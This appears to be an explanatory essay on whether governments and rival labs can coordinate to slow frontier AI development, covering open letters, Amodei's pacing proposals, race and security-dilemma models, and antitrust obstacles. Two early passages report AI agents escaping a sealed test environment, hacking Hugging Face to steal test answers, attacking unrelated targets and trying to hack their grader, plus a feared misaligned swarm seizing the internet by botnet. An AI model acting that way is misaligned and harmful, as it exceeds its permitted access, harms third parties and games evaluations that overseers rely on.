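# Can Governments Slow an AI Race? Outside Coordination as a Safety Mechanism for AGI

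## What would it mean for governments to slow AI development, and who asks them to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Developers define it differently, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI is one of a small group of frontier developers, the companies or state programmes that build the most capable AI models of their time. Others in the United States are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies compete with them. All of them need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models.

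In 2026 many people who lead or work for AI companies asked governments to help slow AI development, or at least to prepare to. Most of them want pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause goes further and halts capability gains for a set time or until a condition is met. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide pause and predicts that no single company or country will go first, because money and power go to whoever builds the next system soonest. Unilateral restraint means a developer slows down without assurance that its rivals will do the same. Outside coordination means restraint that depends on rival companies, the developer's own government or foreign governments.

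Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing and training their successors, so that each generation may arrive faster than the one before. AI systems do only part of this work so far. At Anthropic, AI models write about 80 percent of the code, and in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Lines of code are a loose measure of research progress, since researchers also have to choose what to try and wait for results. The fear is that if the trend continues until AI development no longer depends on people, new systems could arrive faster than people can check them.

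### What a government could slow

"Slowing AI" can refer to several different restrictions, with different effects.

- A government can hold back the release of a finished model, or limit it to chosen customers. The public waits. The developer still has the model and can go on building.
- It can restrict internal use, which is whatever a developer does with a model before release or without ever releasing it. If that model writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor, a limit here slows capability gains directly.
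- It can limit training runs by size, by frequency or by a compulsory wait between them. New abilities come largely from new runs, so this slows gains as well.
- It can restrict research. Better methods get more capability out of the same compute, so research affects the pace even when nobody builds another data centre. Ideas are also very hard to police.
- It can restrict the supply of chips. The effect arrives late, because existing data centres keep running, and it falls on whoever loses access. Export controls slow a foreign rival. Slowing the whole frontier would take a limit on total supply.

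Release is the easiest of these to see and to order, and US officials have already intervened there. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a third. Such delays mainly postpone public access, but they can also affect the pace of development indirectly, because sales help pay for compute and competitors can train their own models on a released model's answers (distillation). A long delay might therefore slow the followers more than the leader.

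AI models can also be dangerous before release. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype not meant for release, broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 AI agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered the prototype.

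### Earlier promises to cooperate

The idea that developers should stop racing as AGI approaches predates the current alarm. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that late-stage development might become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but one example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

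This assist clause applied only if someone else was ahead, left OpenAI to judge whose values were acceptable, and gave governments no role.

Governments entered the plan in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited the assist clause, but added that AGI efforts would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". It suggested that the most advanced efforts might agree to limit how fast they increased the compute for new models. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and thought major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. That May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) floated a collective yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, backed by an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This was in effect a proposal for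 pacing, more than three years before the term caught on.

OpenAI's later wording is looser than that of these earlier documents. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), writing as the company's chief executive, expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. *Our principles* omits the assist clause, a specific promise about OpenAI's own conduct, and instead gives an expectation about what several parties will do together, without specifying a trigger.

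### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say nobody can predict how much that would accelerate progress, and they see a real risk that AI capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They conclude that society may need the option to gain time. But they say each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together.

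In a single sentence, they ask the US government to support joint work with other countries on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They neither specify the tools nor ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan reported that the developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

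The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, of whom 267 stayed anonymous, by the count of akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from that day. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. They include:

- from Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and several co-founders
- from OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen
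- from Google DeepMind, head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan
- from Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao
- Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

The list is notable for the seniority of its signatories, since only a small share of staff signed. An early tally quoted by thezvi, which used LinkedIn figures for the size of each workforce, put that share at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. xAI was conspicuously absent from the list.

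Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore closer to a statement of corporate policy by the two companies than to a staff revolt, so commercial interest may have played some part in it.

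The signatories agree on less than their joint text suggests. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He thought that involving only the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Micah Carroll, a colleague at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. Both could sign because the text was carefully worded. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger.

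Other critics doubted the premise. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." Some suspected established companies of wanting rules that would keep newcomers out. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The competitive pressure described in the letter is an answer to Sinofsky, and its strength depends on how much a company would lose by slowing down alone. Catalini's objection is harder to answer, because the signatories themselves say that countries are under the same pressure.

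The industry was also divided. Four days before the letter appeared, Microsoft had led another one defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Some 235 companies signed Microsoft's letter, and Willison notes that OpenAI later joined them. Widely available models would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because a limit on a few large developers would not affect copies already in circulation.

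### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) went from asking for the option to slow AI development to asking for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned (as far from doing what its developers intended) could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He presented this as a personal worry, not a measured estimate.

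Amodei's plan has three steps, though he does not insist on a strict order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who check whether the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as internal risk teams. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too. Evaluators would let others confirm that a company had slowed, though their presence alone would not slow it.

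In the second step, developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to hold back may break competition law, so this step needs government support. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes the requested support as an antitrust waiver.

In the third, global step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. They would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later. Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because nobody could easily verify it. By November, when he set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,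 2026), he called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable.

He adds the condition that American companies should not slow down while Chinese companies are free to advance. In the meantime, he wants the United States to keep its chip controls and try to widen its lead, so that both sides have more room to negotiate later. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the country to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The United States can do both only if the chip controls slow China more than the United States slows itself.

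The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the company that now includes xAI) endorsed the essay within 48 hours, but their support may be weaker than it looks. Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay public access without much slowing the development of new capabilities.

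Amodei saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023 but sees more reason to slow down now, because researchers could make better use of the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for those risks was, Amodei writes, like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

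The argument is plausible, and OpenAI made a related point in 2023, writing that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it also makes it hard to decide when to slow down. If developers always learn more from more capable models, they can always find a reason to build one more first. The benefit also depends on how developers use the extra time, which a speed limit alone does not determine.

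Each version of the request, from the employees' letter to Amodei's third step, relies on governments to do what companies say they cannot do themselves. But the employees wrote that countries, as well as companies, face pressure not to slow down, and President Trump has described the stakes for the United States in similar terms: "Whoever wins AI, wins." If governments fear losing the race as much as companies do, appealing to them may only shift the problem from companies to governments.

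## Why is it hard for one AI company to slow down alone?

Nothing prevents an AI company from stopping, as Steven Sinofsky points out, but the company would bear all the losses from stopping, while the safety benefit would depend largely on its rivals. If they carried on, a less careful developer might build a dangerous system almost as soon. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead.

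### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

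A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When *µ* is large, a team gains little by skimping.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*, and one considers cutting its *s* by a tiny amount *ε*.

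- The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*.

The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

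With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases. If both teams chose complete safety, there would be no risk of disaster and each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5.

Neither team can make the race safe alone. If one chooses complete safety while the other stays at a safety level of 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50 to 12.5 percent and its payoff halves. The risk of disaster falls only to about 44 percent, because the less careful team now usually wins. Even if both started at complete safety, either could raise its own payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54 by cutting its safety level, *s*, to about 0.8.

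The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. They give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
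| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival that was close to AGI would have worked this way.

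In the model, a race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows its position also knows when a risk is worth taking. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Frontier developers in 2026 are closer to knowing each other's capabilities than to ignorance, since anyone can test a rival's AI model once it is on sale.

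This does not mean that companies should hide their safety work from each other, because the information in the model concerns capability. Teams in the model also choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and cannot make promises or check whether rivals keep them. Armstrong and colleagues note that agreements might let teams escape the equilibrium, and that secrecy could make those agreements harder to reach.

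The result also depends on strong assumptions. One is that there is a single winner, and that coming second is worth little to a hostile team. Another is that safety only slows a team down, though real customers may pay more for a reliable product. A third is that all the teams judge the danger correctly, which is optimistic. The percentages are therefore illustrations, not forecasts, but it is clear enough that the pressure grows when rivals are close together and when they care more about winning than about who gets hurt.

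### When do rivals cooperate?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety instead of cutting back on it. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust each other to cooperate, if they all gain a lot when everyone does, and if they all lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when others do not, and if it would gain little by exploiting the others' restraint.

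The shared losses are easier to see in 2026 than in 2019. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The shared gains are also fairly clear to the companies. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment researcher interviewed in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, thought most developers would rather catch up on safety before accelerating further.

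AI companies now have less trust in each other. Researcher Scott Singer says the science of verifying that companies are keeping their word is still at an early stage. A company that slows down alone probably also has more to lose than before. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and shareholders who pay that much expect growth. The advantage of continuing while rivals hold back may have grown the most, because if AI speeds up AI research, the company that continues could turn a small lead into a large one.

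### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish policies on which safeguards they will add as their models become more dangerous. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

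Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, distinguishes what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

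Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
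- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument too, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The promise that applies to a leader resembles the rule in the race model, where the front-runner can be only as safe as its lead allows. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the model predicts the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

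In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI reserves a narrower right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026).

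Google DeepMind took a similar position in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The reasoning behind such clauses is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second company may achieve little by refusing to help with the same task, because criminals can use the rival's model. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control. Each misaligned system is a separate source of danger, so another carelessly built system could add to the risk even if a rival has already released one.

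Companies could also keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another. Company A might relax a safeguard because of company B, and company C might then cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would limit how much it relaxed its safeguards, but that limit would still depend on the least careful company.

### What can one company achieve alone?

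Anthropic tried some unilateral restraint in November 2026 by postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei, the CEO, said he would extend it if necessary.

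Dozens of engineers have already moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that it will make up for some, but not all, of the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

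He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of the setback to Anthropic, but dangerous capabilities may arrive only slightly later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median delay of only two to three days, which he says is probably a slight underestimate.

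Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that simulates how AI progress might speed up as AI systems take over AI research. The group compares when AI would reach milestones, such as fully automating AI research or being able to do nearly all white-collar work, with and without a restriction. Its estimates are rough because they are medians across wide ranges of possible outcomes.

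Delaying a training run by six weeks sets the company back by only a few days, because its researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have. When the run starts, it can use whatever they have found. If the simulation is right, this work makes up for more than nine-tenths of the delay.

A waiting period causes more delay because it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the acceleration, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait that Amodei wants to make law would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

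Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's simulation to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Because these studies share a simulation, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

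Others doubt how much Anthropic has given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing. The filing also warned investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. The blogger believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret.

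Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. A company can evidently survive a delay of a few months, but at that rate, a delay of a year or more would put it well behind rivals that kept building.

### Can good practice spread?

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards through a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and rivals copy it. Competitors can adopt published safety techniques, and detailed risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. Recruitment adds pressure too. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies nearly always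 become much more interested in the practice.

OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in letting in embedded evaluators fits this account. But Amodei admits that staying in the lead, which gives a company more influence over others, also speeds up the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards both better safety and superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best current safety practice is far from adequate. Amodei has said that the race to the top works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz thinks weakens the case for staying in front. He also doubts how completely safety practices spread between companies. By his account, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

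AI companies have most reason to copy practices that cost little and attract recruits or customers, and a long delay does neither. Anthropic's policy reflects this. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development. A race to the top can therefore raise the standard of safety work without doing much to slow development.

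### Why can't the companies just agree?

An agreement among the leading companies would limit the pace of development directly, and several of their chief executives say they want one. The companies would first have to decide what to limit. In the interview with Leicht and Singer, Leicht lists some possibilities: the capabilities of new models, the use of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running existing models and developing new ones. The companies would then need a way to check compliance. Nearly every major developer would also have to join, and Leicht warns that if even one stayed out, the world would face almost as much risk as it would without an agreement.

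Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke against slowing down two days before Amodei's September essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in opposing a slowdown because it sells chips to the companies that would be slowing down. However, a pact among developers could work without Nvidia's consent.

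American antitrust law is a more general obstacle. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better products looks much like a cartel's agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not protect such a pact. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts are usually more lenient towards joint technical standards, so companies could agree on how to test a model with less legal risk than on how fast to build the next one. A company that decides by itself to slow down does not have this problem.

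Even public support for a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' endorsements of a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will need to prove an agreement, since rivals may lawfully reach the same opinion and announce it. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the details of a slowdown with each other.

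Altman thought safety work need not wait for the antitrust waiver Amodei had requested. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026, most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies judge which discussions regulators were likely to tolerate, but it would not bind a court in a private lawsuit such as the subscribers'. Companies that wanted protection from lawsuits by their own customers would still need Congress to change the law.

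## Do countries face the same pressure as companies?

The case for thinking that governments would meet the same obstacle as companies has four steps:

1. No AI company can slow down for long by itself, because its rivals would overtake it.
2. A government can make all the companies on its territory slow down together.
3. A government that does this has reason to fear a foreign rival whose companies carry on.
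4. No authority stands above states and can make them all slow down.

The claim about companies holds for long delays, though Anthropic survived a delay of a few months. Governments have power over companies on their own territory, but fear of a foreign rival can keep them from using it, and companies sometimes encourage that fear. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that OpenAI opposed some American rules, including rules on copyrighted material, by saying that they would hurt the country in its race with China.

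The argument depends most on the fear of a rival. Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two countries, that a government would still worry about a rival abroad after bringing all its own developers under one rule, and the rival would have the same worry. How much either should worry depends on how close the other is, whether it is trying to get ahead, and what it would gain.

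The lack of a world government to enforce a slowdown makes cooperation between countries difficult but not impossible. It also means that no higher authority can forbid them from slowing down together. American antitrust law may stop two AI companies from agreeing on a slower pace, while two governments are free to sign such an agreement. Gan points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arms, and that nearly every country joined in phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

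### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call this kind of pressure a security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe and respond in kind, and all may end up less secure even if none wanted a fight. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis identified two conditions that explain why the problem is severe at some times and mild at others.

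The pressure on a country depends partly on whether attack has the advantage over defence. If it is easier to destroy a rival's forces than to protect one's own, a state gains by striking first, and even a small increase in the rival's strength is alarming. If defence has the advantage, a state can make itself fairly safe without threatening its neighbours, and it can wait before responding to their actions.

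The other is whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fortresses cannot be used to invade, so a state that builds them instead of tanks shows that it wants to be left alone. An aggressor has to buy different weapons, which gives its neighbours some warning.

Jervis called a situation "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence, and "doubly stable" when defence has the advantage and looks different from attack. Leaders' beliefs about which has the advantage can matter as much as the facts. In 1914 many European leaders expected attack to win quickly and hurried to move first, although trench warfare soon proved them wrong.

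Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI would favour attack over defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the arguments. Some analysts fear that AI could help to invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. Others worry about a leak-proof missile shield, because a state that need not fear retaliation is freer to attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. But a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis, as in 1914.

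AI does badly on the second condition. The same model can find security holes for people who repair them and people who exploit them, and a foreign observer cannot easily tell how it is being used. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed for this reason, but they make an exception for a project to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and no economy would depend on it yet, so other countries could distinguish it from ordinary civilian AI.

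That exception looks weaker now than it did in 2024. The developers closest to automating AI research also sell chatbots and coding tools. They use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train new models, so an observer could count the chips without learning what they were for. Katzke and Futerman warned that their exception might fail if developers learned to train models across many sites or with much less compute.

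### When would a state rather hold back?

Two states in a security dilemma may still be able to cooperate, depending on how they rank the possible outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the view of those who favour racing. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
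| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Suppose both governments now come to believe that racing could destroy them. If they only lower the value of a race between the two, from 2 to 1, they will still race, because racing alone still pays 4 and falling behind still pays 0. The choice changes once racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. A government might conclude this if it feared losing control of its own AI even with no competitor in sight, or if it doubted that a lead would let it dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count the benefits of working together on safety, and arrive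 at these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one can run off and catch a hare. Each prefers the stag as long as the others stay. Similarly, each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

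Each government will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then A's expected payoff is 5*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in three. That threshold is only illustrative, because the argument supports the order of the payoffs and not their exact size. But the example shows why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections would not have to be perfect. The more two countries gain from mutual restraint, the less confidence each of them needs. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

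Without that confidence, fear of disaster is not enough to make a government hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will accept the 10 percent risk. If an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent, the same government would hold back.

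*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how much a government would have to fear losing control of AI to pause. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state can still win, and its AI is then safe, so pausing resembles very careful development more than a full stop. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

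Suppose that the winner takes everything and that the more capable state usually wins (*W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 in the model). The formulas then give these results:

- If the two states are equally capable, both race when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.
- If one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, both race when *C* is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the follower races. Above 3.6 both pause.

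The middle range in the second case fits Christian Catalini's doubt that China would wait. A moderate fear of catastrophe can stop the leader, which is likely to win anyway, without stopping a follower that sees a chance to overtake. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states competing over risky technology, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower will not use a dangerous technology until it has caught up.

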